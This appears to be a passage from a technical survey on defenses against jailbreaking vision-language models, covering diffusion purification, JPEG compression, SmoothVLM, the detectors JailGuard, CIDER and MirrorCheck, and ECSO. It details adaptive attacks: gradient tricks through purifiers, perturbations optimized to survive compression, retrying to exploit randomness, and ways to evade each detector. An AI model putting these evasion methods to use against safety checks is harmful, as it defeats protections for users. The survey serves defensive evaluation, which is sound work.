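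The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice small numerical errors can spoil the gradient. As with GDMP, Lee and Kim used a shortened purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. They attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and brings the image back within the allowed limit after each one. They also averaged the gradient over 20 random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Li and colleagues computed the gradient of the complete purifier by storing only some of the intermediate steps and recomputing the rest. The table shows how DiffPure's robust accuracy depends on the attack.

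| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | Purifier ignored | 81.45% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Shortened purifier | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, averaged | Shortened purifier | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, averaged | Full purifier | 45.83% |

Li and colleagues found that doubling either the number of optimization steps or the number of random draws did not make the attack noticeably stronger. Accuracy of about 46% is still far above that of an ordinary classifier, which such attacks reduce to almost zero, but well below the 66.01% that Lee and Kim measured for a classifier of the same size trained on attacked images. Adding purification to a classifier already trained this way lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

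Part of the remaining 46% comes from randomness, since DiffPure draws new noise each time. Liu and Wei found that the draw affects the purified image about 170 times as much as the perturbation does. Averaging gradients over many draws did not let the attacker fully overcome this randomness. In an evaluation that Liu and Wei cite, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 16.8% when the attacker knew the exact draw. Nie and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect when they removed the random noise from the backward steps. Robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

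The rest of the protection seems genuine. Liu and Wei found that, when the random draw is held fixed, purification moves slightly different versions of an image closer together, reducing the radius of the group to about a quarter of what it was. A perturbation can therefore change the classifier's input less.

Whether protection from randomness should count is disputed. An attacker can't predict the random numbers that a hosted service's purifier will draw, so 16.8% understates the protection against a single attempt. But a jailbreak needs to work only once. If the attacker sends the same image twenty times, the purifier draws new random numbers each time, and one draw may let the perturbation through. The figure of about 46% therefore probably overstates the protection of a service that allows unlimited retries.

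### Adaptive tests of the VLM purifiers

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against an adaptive attack on captioning and question answering, but not on jailbreaks. The attack used BPDA, and some runs averaged over three random draws. With 100 images per test and perturbations of up to 8/255, the averaged attack lowered LLaVA's score on COCO captions only from 122.2 to 114.9. The largest drop from the undefended model's score on clean images was on TextVQA, from 36.9 to 21.7. DiffCAP itself caused most of that drop, since the model scored 25.1 with DiffCAP and no attack.

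These results are weak evidence that DiffCAP resists an informed attacker. DiffPure kept 81.45% robust accuracy under BPDA, but better gradients cut this to about 46%. The attack on DiffCAP also used only three draws, compared with 20 against DiffPure. Averaging should make an attack stronger, yet on OpenFlamingo, the other VLM in the test, DiffCAP's COCO score was higher with averaging (83.4) than without (79.9). This may be chance, since the test used only 100 images, or the attack may have been far from the best available. Fu and colleagues argue that the varying number of noise steps makes DiffCAP's gradient hard to approximate, but this could also mean that BPDA misses perturbations that would defeat DiffCAP. An obvious next test would fix the number of steps that DiffCAP chose for an image and compute the gradient through the denoiser, as Li and colleagues did for DiffPure.

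Zhu and colleagues reported results for CoDefend only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones, so we don't know how well it would work against an attacker who has a copy of it.

DiffPure's lower figures come from classifiers of small photographs and may not apply directly to jailbreaks. Making a VLM write a harmful answer could be harder than changing a classifier's label, and VLM images are larger, so the full gradient takes more compute. But larger images also give the attacker more pixels to change. Until someone runs a full-gradient jailbreak attack on a purified VLM, the classifier results are the best available guide, and they suggest that purification makes adaptive perturbation attacks harder but doesn't stop them.

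### The three test inputs

For input A, a perturbed photo with a typed harmful question, a purifier will probably remove the perturbation if the attacker didn't account for the purifier when making it. The VLM then receives an ordinary photo and the same harmful question, and it refuses as often as it would have without the attack. This is enough for a model that refuses reliably, but MiniGPT-4 still answered 14 of 40 such questions.

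Input B, the harmful request written in the image, should pass through almost unchanged, because a diffusion model treats clear, large letters as part of the picture. The closest evidence comes from handwritten digits, which CLIP identified correctly 79.6% of the time after an attack and purification with DiffCAP, compared with 75.2% for the untouched originals. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested a readable attack. Purification might blur a request in very small print, but the attacker can use a larger font.

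Purifying Input C, the photo of a medicine label, can do real harm. On questions about text in clean images, LLaVA lost about a quarter of its correct answers after purification with DiffCAP and more than 40% with DiffPure. A diffusion model replaces unclear details with plausible ones, so a blurred "15 mg" could come back as a sharp "75 mg", with nothing to show the user or the VLM that the number had changed. The operator can't avoid this by purifying only attacked images unless they can reliably tell which ones those are.

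## JPEG compression and other simple image changes

Saving an image as a JPEG takes a small fraction of the time that diffusion purification needs, and many services already do it to save storage and bandwidth. JPEG compression drops detail that people barely notice, so it might remove a faint perturbation as a side effect.

### How JPEG discards information

A JPEG encoder separates an image's brightness from its colour and usually stores the colour at lower resolution. It then cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, which range from completely flat to a fine checkerboard. The discrete cosine transform gives the strength of each pattern, called its coefficient:

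$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,c_u c_v\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here f(x, y) is a pixel's value minus 128, u and v run from 0 to 7 and set how quickly the pattern varies across and down the block, and c is 1/√2 when its index is 0 and 1 otherwise. This step loses nothing. The loss comes when the encoder divides each coefficient by a quantization step Q and rounds to a whole number. The decoder can only multiply back:

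$$\hat F = Q\cdot\mathrm{round}(F/Q)$$

JPEG uses larger rounding steps for fine patterns than for coarse ones, and a lower quality setting enlarges all the steps. With the standard brightness table, the steps range from 1 to 12 at quality 95 and from 2 to 24 at quality 90.

One fairly fine pattern has a step of 4 at quality 95 and 8 at quality 90. Suppose its coefficient is 16 in the clean image and a perturbation raises it to 19.

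| Setting | Clean image after JPEG | Attacked image after JPEG | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 95, step 4 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Quality 90, step 8 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The perturbation rounds away at quality 90 and slightly grows at quality 95. But the result also depends on the clean value. If the perturbation had moved the coefficient from 19 to 22, quality 90 would have rounded these values to 16 and 24, turning a change of 3 into a change of 8. JPEG works well on faint noise mainly because most fine patterns in a photo have coefficients near zero, where small changes round back to zero.

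Rounding can't erase a strong perturbation. If an attacker changes every pixel's brightness by 32 levels out of 255, the 64 coefficients in a block have a root-mean-square change of 32, which is more than the largest rounding step at quality 90. Compression may still spoil such an attack by disturbing a finely tuned pattern, but most of the pattern remains in the image.

### Jailbreak images after compression

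In *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested JPEG compression against two attacks of this strength. Each uses a single optimized image to jailbreak a model on many different typed requests. The older attack, toxic continuation, optimizes the image so that the model continues sentences that are already abusive. The newer attack also optimizes the image so that the model follows harmless openings such as "Humans need" with abusive words, but uses this second objective in only 10% to 20% of its optimization steps.

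The table shows ASR as judged by the guard model Llama Guard 3. AdvBench and StrongREJECT are sets of harmful requests.

| Model and test | Attack | No JPEG | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Clean image, no JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, AdvBench | Older | 77.9% | 75.3% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| InstructBLIP, AdvBench | New | 83.6% | 82.9% | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| InstructBLIP, StrongREJECT | Older | 83.0% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 75.2% |
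| InstructBLIP, StrongREJECT | New | 87.2% | 85.1% | 83.3% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, AdvBench | Older | 25.5% | 16.7% | 15.9% | 16.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, AdvBench | New | 58.6% | 39.7% | 34.8% | 16.9% |

On AdvBench, JPEG compression at quality 90 removed the whole effect of the older attack on both models. Quality 95 did the same on LLaVA-1.5 but had almost no effect on InstructBLIP. On StrongREJECT, neither setting helped InstructBLIP against the older attack.

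Kim and colleagues describe their new attack as robust to compression. This is true on LLaVA-1.5, where the attack kept about 40% of its advantage over a clean image at quality 90, but on InstructBLIP it kept only 3.5 points of a 21.5-point advantage on AdvBench. The results also depend on the judge. Detoxify, a classifier that looks for abusive language, flagged 44.3% of InstructBLIP's AdvBench replies under the new attack without compression, 40.6% at quality 95 and 6.0% at quality 90. Light compression can evidently change what an attack does without stopping it, since quality 95 raised the share of replies flagged under the older attack from 7.8% to 17.9%.

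InstructBLIP gives unsafe replies to many of the AdvBench requests even with a clean image, so a defense that completely removed the attack's effect would still leave the rate at 62.1%. Neither attack was adapted to the defense.

### An attack optimized through JPEG

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) tested attacks in which the attacker expects compression. They attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two models that convert images, sounds and text into vectors in a shared space, so that a photo of a dog lies near the word "dog". The attacker perturbs a photo by up to 16/255 to move its vector close to that of an unrelated text. The attack succeeds if the model picks that text as the photo's label.

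Without a defense, the attack succeeded on all 100 test images for both models. JPEG compression reduced the success rate to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. New perturbations, optimized through a differentiable approximation of JPEG, succeeded 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP after real JPEG compression.

This resistance made the attack weaker in other ways. On ImageBind, the new perturbations succeeded only 72% of the time on uncompressed images, and they brought the photo less close to the target text. The cosine similarity after compression was 0.40, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary attack on an uncompressed image. But 0.40 was still more than enough, because a genuine photo and its own label score only about 0.29.

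These tests measured wrong labels, not harmful answers, but they are relevant to jailbreaks because some jailbreak attacks work the same way, by giving a harmless-looking picture nearly the same vector as a picture of a bomb or a gun. Nobody has shown that a jailbreak image optimized through JPEG does equally well on a current VLM, but nothing about JPEG suggests it would be hard. The compression is public and deterministic, so an attacker can check each attempt on their own computer.

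### When compression makes attacks stronger

JPEG can also make a classifier easier to attack. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) compressed images first and then let the attacker perturb the compressed version. They explain the effect in terms of the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label:

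$$m(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x)$$

Compression removes detail that the classifier uses, so the margin shrinks and a smaller perturbation is enough to change the label. One experiment tested this by sampling a grid of slightly altered versions around each of 100 correctly classified images. As JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the classifier got fewer of these versions right and the average margin shrank.

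The size of the effect is uncertain. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a one-step attack on compressed images left a ResNet-18 classifier with 8.46% accuracy. Evans and colleagues give two figures for the same attack without compression, 23.4% in their discussion and 10.03% in their results, so compression lowered accuracy by either about 15 points or less than 2. A stronger attack with many steps was slightly less effective on compressed images, leaving 4.73% accuracy compared with 0.01% without compression. Evans and colleagues also describe the perturbation limits as identical, but their default settings list larger limits for the attacks on compressed images.

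Better evidence comes from six classifiers that earlier researchers had hardened against attacks. With a stated limit of 8/255 throughout, the many-step attack left accuracy 4.5 to 8.2 points lower on compressed images than on uncompressed ones. Compression itself probably caused some of that gap, since JPEG at quality 25 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, from 80.10% to 66.29% without any attack.

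All these experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show that compression makes VLMs easier to jailbreak. They also compressed the images before attacking them, while a defender would compress them afterwards. When Evans and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-100 images first and then compressed them, accuracy rose from 23.38% to 45.86%. An operator should therefore compress an image on its own server, after the last point at which an attacker could alter it.

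### Resizing and blurring

Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, and blurring does nearly the same without changing the size. If a perturbation raises one pixel and lowers the next, averaging partly cancels the two changes while preserving larger shapes.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far blurring an image moves its vector in ImageBind. The cosine similarity between the vectors before and after blurring was 0.75 for clean photos and 0.21 for attacked ones. Blurring moved attacked images well away from where the attacker had put them, which would probably break the attack, although the researchers did not report success rates after blurring. For perturbations optimized to survive JPEG, the similarity was 0.64, so they were also fairly resistant to blurring even though they had not been optimized against it.

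Resizing and blurring are easier for an attacker to bypass than JPEG compression because their gradients can be computed exactly rather than approximated. Most VLMs already resize every image to fit the vision encoder, and an attacker with a copy of the model can include that step in the optimization. Choosing the size at random slows the optimization but doesn't prevent it, as Athalye and colleagues showed when they broke the random resizing defense.

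### SmoothVLM and its guarantee

Randomized smoothing runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it as a defense against adversarial patches. A patch attack changes a small area of the image as much as the attacker likes and leaves the rest unchanged.

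Their defense, SmoothVLM, works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the image and turn a random share p of the pixels black in each.
2. Run the VLM on every copy.
3. Have a language model judge whether each reply contains what the attacker wanted.
4. Take a majority vote and return a random reply from the winning side.

The test used 300 patched images that had all succeeded against the undefended model. With ten copies, the attack success rate fell below 5% on LLaVA-1.5. The defended model's replies matched its replies to the original image 67.3% to 95.0% of the time, depending on the settings.

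The judging step would be difficult to reproduce in practice because the judge checks whether a reply means the same as the attacker's target text, which a real defender doesn't know. An operator would instead need a general test for harmful replies, and that test's errors would affect the vote.

Sun and colleagues call SmoothVLM certifiable and derive the probability that it defeats a patch of M pixels:

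$$P=\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(N,\alpha)\ge N/2\big],\qquad \alpha\ge(1-\eta)\,\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(M,p)\ge qM\big]$$

Here Bin(n, r) is the number of successes in n independent tries that each succeed with probability r, and α is the probability that a single masked copy defeats the attack. The formula for α assumes that the patch nearly always fails once a share q of its pixels is black, and η is the small chance that it still works. With nine copies, an α of 0.9 gives a 99.9% chance of a successful defense. With an α of 0.4, the vote lowers the chance from 40% for a single copy to 27%. The masking rate also has to exceed q. If a patch of 1,000 pixels fails when 15% of them are black, masking 20% of the image will almost always defeat it, but masking 10% almost never will.

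SmoothVLM's guarantee therefore covers only patches that are fragile in this way, not those that survive masking. It also doesn't cover faint perturbations spread over the whole image, to which Sun and colleagues say their defense remains vulnerable. And it concerns only whether the attacker's chosen text appears, so the winning reply could still be wrong. Ordinary randomized smoothing for classifiers gives a much stronger guarantee: no perturbation below a certain length can change the label, however the attacker made it. But it can take 100,000 runs per image, compared with 10 to 20 for SmoothVLM.

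The evidence that patches are fragile comes from the researchers' own experiments. Their adaptive attack, which averaged over random masks, rarely succeeded because the optimizer never got close enough to its target. They argue that a thorough version would be intractable, since an ordinary attack takes half an hour and averaging would multiply that by at least ten. But a determined attacker could run one graphics processor for five hours and reuse the resulting image. Stronger attacks have often broken defenses that passed their first adaptive test, so the assumption that patches are fragile needs independent testing.

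### What these changes are good for

JPEG compression at about quality 90 is a reasonable default for a service that accepts images from the public. It takes very little compute and weakens many perturbations that people made for an undefended model and then shared online. For input A, the perturbed photo with a typed harmful question, the model then responds to the question roughly as if the photo were clean. An operator shouldn't rely on compression to stop an attacker who knows about it, and should test the exact quality setting, since 95 and 90 gave very different results on InstructBLIP.

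These changes probably won't stop input B, the harmful request written in the image. Large letters survive compression and moderate blurring, and every copy in a SmoothVLM vote would show the same words. Processing heavy enough to make the text unreadable would also make input C, the medicine label, unreadable. Light JPEG compression is safer for the label than a diffusion model because it tends to smudge small print rather than generate a sharp new number. SmoothVLM is harder to justify for everyday use because it needs about ten runs of the VLM plus a judge for every image, and took up to a minute in the researchers' tests.

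## Detecting attacks by changing the input and comparing the results

SmoothVLM makes several altered copies of an image and returns an answer that the model gives for most of them. Consistency detection also alters the input but treats differences between the answers as the sign of an attack, assuming that alterations disrupt attacks more easily than ordinary inputs.

JailGuard compares the model's answers to altered versions of the input, CIDER compares how well the image matches the question before and after altering the image, and MirrorCheck compares the original image with a new one generated from the model's caption.

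### JailGuard

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JAILGUARD*, built a detector that handles text and images and doesn't need the model's weights. It works as follows:

1. Make N altered copies of the input, eight by default.
2. Send each copy to the protected model and collect the answers.
3. Turn each answer into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words, and compute the cosine similarity S between every pair of answers.
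4. Rescale each answer's similarities so that they add up to 1.
5. Measure how much these rescaled lists differ from each other, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two lists are identical.
6. Flag the input if any divergence reaches a threshold, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

Steps 4 and 5 use these formulas, where i and j are two of the answers:

$$Q_i(k)=\frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}|S_{im}|},\qquad D_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}Q_i(k)\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

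JailGuard has 18 ways of altering an input, called mutators. Eight alter text, for example by inserting punctuation or translating the prompt into another language and back, and the other ten alter images. By default, JailGuard picks one of three image mutators at random for each copy: blurring, rotating by up to 180 degrees, or reducing the number of colour levels.

Suppose JailGuard makes three copies of an attack. The model gives harmful instructions for the first two and refuses the third. With invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

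| Answer | Similarity to answers 1, 2 and 3 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1: gives instructions | 1.00, 0.95, 0.40 | 0.43, 0.40, 0.17 |
| 2: gives instructions | 0.95, 1.00, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.43, 0.17 |
| 3: refuses | 0.40, 0.40, 1.00 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.56 |

The divergence between answers 1 and 2 is about 0.001, but between answers 1 and 3 it is 0.38, about 15 times the image threshold, so JailGuard flags the input. If the model had given similar instructions for all three copies, the largest divergence would have been around 0.001 and the attack would have passed. JailGuard also flags the input if every answer contains a refusal phrase, however similar the answers are.

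The test set had 11,000 items and 15 types of attack. It included only attacks that had succeeded against the undefended model, which was GPT-3.5 Turbo for text and MiniGPT-4 for images. JailGuard's accuracy was 86.14% on text and 82.90% on images. Accuracy mixes two kinds of error, which the reported precision and recall make it possible to separate:

| Test | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Accuracy |
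|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 86.1% of 4,000 | 13.8% of 6,000 | 86.14% |
| Images | 88.3% of 400 | 20.7% of 600 | 82.90% |

A detector that never flagged anything would score 60% on either test. The figures are probably also a little optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and mix of mutators using 70% of the data, then reported results on all of it.

More copies give JailGuard more chances to find an answer that differs from the rest. In a smaller test, raising the number of copies from 2 to 32 increased the share of image attacks caught from 60% to 100%. But more copies also produce more odd answers to harmless inputs, so for most mutators accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies. Cutting the number from 8 to 4 slightly reduced both accuracy and the share of attacks caught, and the researchers recommend 4 to 6 copies when computation is scarce.

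Even with four copies, the model must generate four extra answers for every request, including harmless ones. With eight copies, checking a prompt used 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, or about one US cent at GPT-3.5 prices. A service can generate the answers in parallel so the check takes only one or two seconds, but on MiniGPT-4 this needed about 25% more memory.

### CIDER

CIDER, introduced in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), doesn't need any answers from the protected model. It is based on the idea that a jailbreak perturbation puts harmful content into the image in a form the encoder can detect. The image's vector should therefore be unusually close to that of a harmful question, and removing the perturbation should move the two apart.

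The similarity score alone was a poor guide, because it varied too much from one question to another. CIDER therefore measures the change. It runs a diffusion denoiser on the image for 350 steps, checks the result every 50 steps, and flags the image if at any check

$$\cos(E_{\text{text}},E_{\text{image}})-\cos(E_{\text{text}},E_{\text{denoised}})>\tau$$

Each E is a vector from LLaVA-1.5's text or image encoder. Xu and colleagues set τ so that 95% of clean images passed when paired with harmful questions.

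They tested CIDER on 800 pairs, which combined 160 harmful questions with images from a known perturbation attack. CIDER caught 79.69% of them, whichever model it was protecting. JailGuard's results on the same attack depended heavily on the model:

| Protected model | Caught by JailGuard | Caught by CIDER |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 32.25% | 79.69% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.50% | 79.69% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 69.50% | 79.69% |
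| Qwen-VL | 77.50% | 79.69% |
| GPT-4V | 94.00% | 79.69% |

JailGuard relies on the model refusing at least some of the altered copies. A model with weak safety training may answer all of them, so the answers agree and JailGuard misses the attack. Some of JailGuard's misses did no harm, though, because the test counted every attacked pair, including those that failed to jailbreak the model.

CIDER cut the attack success rate from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. It caught 93.87% of the images from a second perturbation attack. It was much faster than JailGuard, adding about one second per input, while JailGuard multiplied processing time by eight or nine.

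The main drawback was over-refusal. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary image questions, models protected by CIDER scored about 30% lower. Xu and colleagues suspect the scores fell because CIDER refuses outright whenever it flags an image. If refused questions score zero, a drop that large suggests that CIDER flags far more than the 5% of ordinary inputs its threshold was meant to allow. The threshold came from clean images paired with harmful questions, so it may not suit ordinary questions.

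The researchers also tried a less strict response, in which the model answers flagged inputs using the denoised image. This hardly affected MM-Vet scores, but it stopped far fewer attacks because many denoised images could still jailbreak the model.

### MirrorCheck

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, check whether the model has understood the image. The protected model F writes a text t about the image x, an image generator G draws a new picture from that text, and an image encoder I compares the two pictures:

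$$t=F(x),\qquad x'=G(t),\qquad \text{flag if }\cos\big(I(x),I(x')\big)<\tau$$

If a perturbation makes the model describe a photo of a dog as a bowl of fruit, the generator draws fruit and the similarity is low. A stronger version averages the similarity over several encoders. It also picks the generator and encoders at random for each image and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights, to make them harder to attack.

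Fares and colleagues tested this version on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows accuracy for four of the models, with one attack on each.

| Protected model | CIDER | JailGuard | MirrorCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 77% | 80% | 99% |
| LLaVA | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| OpenFlamingo | 84% | 87% | 81% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 85% | 85% | 67% |

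MirrorCheck did best on models whose main job is captioning. In one configuration on MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.65 for clean images and 0.57 for attacked ones, which leaves little room for a threshold to separate them. Generating a picture seems worthwhile, because comparing the image directly with the model's text was right only 51% to 62% of the time across all tests.

These attacks were all designed to make the model describe or classify an image wrongly, which is what MirrorCheck checks for. None of them was a jailbreak. A jailbreak perturbation only has to stop the model from refusing, and the model might still describe the image correctly. We can therefore infer little from these results about how well MirrorCheck detects jailbreaks.

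The full process took about 15 seconds per image. Using 10 generation steps instead of 50 reduced this to 1.2 seconds, and the researchers describe the resulting loss of detection performance as small.

### Whether attacks are more fragile

The premise is plausible for input A, the perturbed photo with a typed harmful question, because even mild processing often disrupts perturbations made for an undefended model. CIDER's results support this. For JailGuard to work, the model must also refuse the typed question once the perturbation is gone.

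Input B, the harmful request written in the image, has no fine pattern to break, but JailGuard still did fairly well on this kind of attack. Its image test included 400 attacks, of which 200 were readable. It missed 47 attacks in total, so it caught at least 153 of the readable ones (76.5%).

But this may not show that readable attacks are fragile. Turning an image upside down or blurring it makes text harder to read, whatever the text says. MiniGPT-4 is an old model, and it may have failed to read some of the copies. The harmless images in the test came from general training sets for VLMs, so the test doesn't measure whether JailGuard can distinguish a harmful page of text from a harmless one. A newer model that reads rotated and blurred text well might give the same harmful answer every time, and JailGuard would then let the attack through.

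CIDER is unlikely to catch input B. Large letters survive denoising, so the image's vector should hardly change, and the typed prompt contains no harmful content to compare it with. Xu and colleagues designed CIDER only for optimized perturbations and suggest using text recognition against readable attacks. MirrorCheck should also miss input B if the model describes the image accurately, because the regenerated picture would then resemble the original. A newer detector, ReCon, also reconstructs a second view of the input. Zhang and colleagues could not include it in their study of encoded attacks, *Blind, Not Weak*, because it had no public implementation.

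Changing a harmless input can also change the model's response. For example, the model may read the dose from one copy of the medicine label (input C) but not from a rotated copy. JailGuard would treat this disagreement as a sign of an attack. MirrorCheck would need a separate caption, because a picture generated from the model's reply to the user, such as "take one tablet twice a day", probably won't look like the label. CIDER may handle the label better, since it reduced MM-Vet scores least on reading text, spatial questions and mathematics.

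Open-ended questions cause false alarms even when nothing is wrong with the copies. For example, when someone asks for names for a friendly group chat, the model can suggest different names each time. Factual questions are safer, but they can also cause false alarms. When GPT-3.5 was asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, it gave the same correct answer to most copies but worded a few answers very differently. The divergence reached 0.11, more than five times the text threshold.

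### Attacks optimized to survive the changes

An attacker who knows about JailGuard can look for a perturbation δ that works on most altered copies:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[\log p\big(y\mid m(x+\delta),\,q\big)\big]$$

Here m is a randomly chosen mutator, q is the typed question and y is the harmful answer the attacker wants. This is expectation over transformation again, with JailGuard's mutators as the random step. If the attack succeeds, the copies all produce similar harmful answers, and JailGuard treats that similarity as a sign that the input is harmless. The optimization could be difficult because the perturbation has to work under rotation as well as blurring. But the attacker only needs the answers to agree on most attempts, not on every possible set of copies.

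Zhang and colleagues ran one adaptive test, against text mutators that concentrate their changes on sentences with many frequently repeated words. The attacker added harmless sentences full of such words as a decoy. On 200 attacks, this lowered detection from 90% to 84% for one mutator and from 84% to 82.5% for another, so the decoy didn't help much. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimizes for matching answers.

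Xu and colleagues tested CIDER only against fixed attacks. CIDER's encoder and denoiser are public, so an attacker could add a penalty to the optimization whenever denoising changes the similarity by more than τ. The attacker could also keep the image's vector away from the typed question's vector from the start. Either constraint might weaken the jailbreak, but we don't know by how much.

MirrorCheck has had the most thorough adaptive test of the three. The attack had to produce a chosen caption while keeping the original and regenerated images similar. A caption consists of separate words and has no useful gradient, so Fares and colleagues trained a small network on 34,000 examples to stand in for the caption step. They also averaged gradients over the random choices. With at least seven encoders, MirrorCheck still detected more than 98% of the attacks, but the test used only 10 image-target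 pairs.

In a second test, the attacker knew which encoders MirrorCheck used. Accuracy fell to 55% with a single encoder, or 50% with noise in the weights. With five encoders, it was 75% without noise and 85% with it. Evading detection also weakened the attack, since the model's captions matched the attacker's target less closely.

Jailbreaks may be harder for MirrorCheck to detect than attacks that cause false captions. A false caption can expose the attack because the picture generated from it doesn't match the original. A jailbreak avoids this problem if the model can describe the image correctly and still answer the harmful question.

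### Reading the model's internal states

A detector can also examine the model's internal activity instead of comparing outputs. PIP, which Fares and colleagues cite, asks the model an irrelevant question about the image and looks for unusual patterns of attention, meaning how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. This kind of detector could avoid JailGuard's eight extra answers. It also doesn't have to assume that changing the image will break an attack, so it might work on readable attacks too, if they leave a recognizable trace.

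As with the activation method of Yin and colleagues, the defender needs access to the model's internals and may have to refit the detector for each model. As with CIDER, an attacker who has the model's weights can include the detector's score in the optimization.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

In JailGuard's image test, 40% of the inputs were attacks, and 74% of its flags were correct. Most services receive a much smaller share of attacks. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, r the share of attacks the detector catches and f the share of harmless inputs it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

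$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a service receives 100,000 images with questions, and one in 1,000 is an attack. At the rates from the image test, JailGuard would catch 88 of the 100 attacks. It would also flag about 20,600 of the 99,900 harmless inputs, so the service would refuse roughly a fifth of harmless requests. Only about 0.4% of all flags would be correct.

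Catching the other 12 attacks would barely change this, because nearly all flags are false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct, JailGuard would have to flag only about one in 1,100 harmless inputs instead of one in five. CIDER would do somewhat better if it flagged only 5% of harmless inputs, the rate its threshold is set to allow, but only about 1.6% of its flags would be correct.

A larger share of JailGuard's flags would be correct where attacks are more common. If one input in 100 were an attack, about 4% of its flags would be correct. A service might see that rate of attacks if it checked only accounts that have already triggered several refusals.

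At these error rates, refusing every flagged input makes little sense. An operator could instead send flagged inputs to a slower, more accurate check, or review accounts with repeated flags. This would spare most harmless users a refusal, but the service would still have to run the first check on every input, and the second check would process about a fifth of all traffic.

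## Replacing the image with a caption

Caption conversion gives the answering model a text description instead of the image. A perturbation can then no longer act on that model through the pixels, and harmful text in the image becomes ordinary text, which VLMs refuse more reliably. However, the answer can use only what the caption mentions. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen et al., 2024) introduces ECSO, which limits this loss of information by writing a caption only when the model's first answer looks harmful.

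### Why removing the image might help

Gou and colleagues first tested how VLMs answer harmful questions with and without an image. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed questions, each paired with a harmless photo that the model doesn't need to answer the question. For example, a question about how to hurt people with skis comes with a photo of a skier. Four of the five models gave harmless replies only about 20% of the time with the photos, but all five did so nearly 100% of the time without them. The harm was entirely in the typed text, so adding a photo was enough to weaken the models' refusals.

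In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause inside three LLaVA models. In the original language models, the internal vectors for harmful and harmless instructions formed separate groups. After the models were trained to use images, the groups stayed mostly separate for text-only input but mixed when the input included an image. Guo and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the image itself rather than to damage from the extra training. Their evidence is two-dimensional plots, which give a visual impression of the separation but don't measure it.

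Gou and colleagues found that the extra training also reduces safety somewhat. When they used the original language model to write ECSO's final answers, InternLM-XComposer's harmless rate on VLSafe rose from 81.6% to 89.0%, while LLaVA-1.5's rose only from 91.8% to 93.3%.

ECSO also relies on models recognizing harm in their own answers. Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them harmful, and asked five VLMs to classify them. LLaVA classified 95.0% correctly, and the other four between 86.9% and 96.6%. LLaVA's accuracy was only 75.6% when it had to judge from the image and question alone.

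This test was easier than real use because the harmful replies all answered harmful requests, while the safe ones all came from ordinary training conversations. A model could score well by detecting suspicious topics, even if it couldn't distinguish a harmful reply from a safe one on the same topic.

### ECSO's four steps

Let F be the VLM, v the image and x the user's question. ECSO calls the same model up to four times:

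1. Answer normally. The draft is ỹ = F(v, x).
2. Judge the draft. The verdict is s = F(v, P_det(x, ỹ)), where the template P_det asks whether the draft is harmful, unsafe and unethical. If the model says no, the user gets the draft and ECSO stops.
3. Caption the image. The caption is c = F(v, P_trans(x)). The template P_trans includes the user's question, so that the caption covers the relevant details.
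4. Answer again without the image. The final answer is y = F(∅, P_gen(c, x)), where ∅ marks the missing image. The template P_gen supplies the caption as a hint and asks for an answer in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL way".

In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, the image contains the words "hack into someone's bank account" and the user types a request for the steps. The model drafts some instructions, labels them harmful and writes a caption that quotes the phrase. It then receives the phrase as text and refuses.

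A request takes two model calls if the draft passes and four if it doesn't. The defense needs no training and no access to the model's weights.

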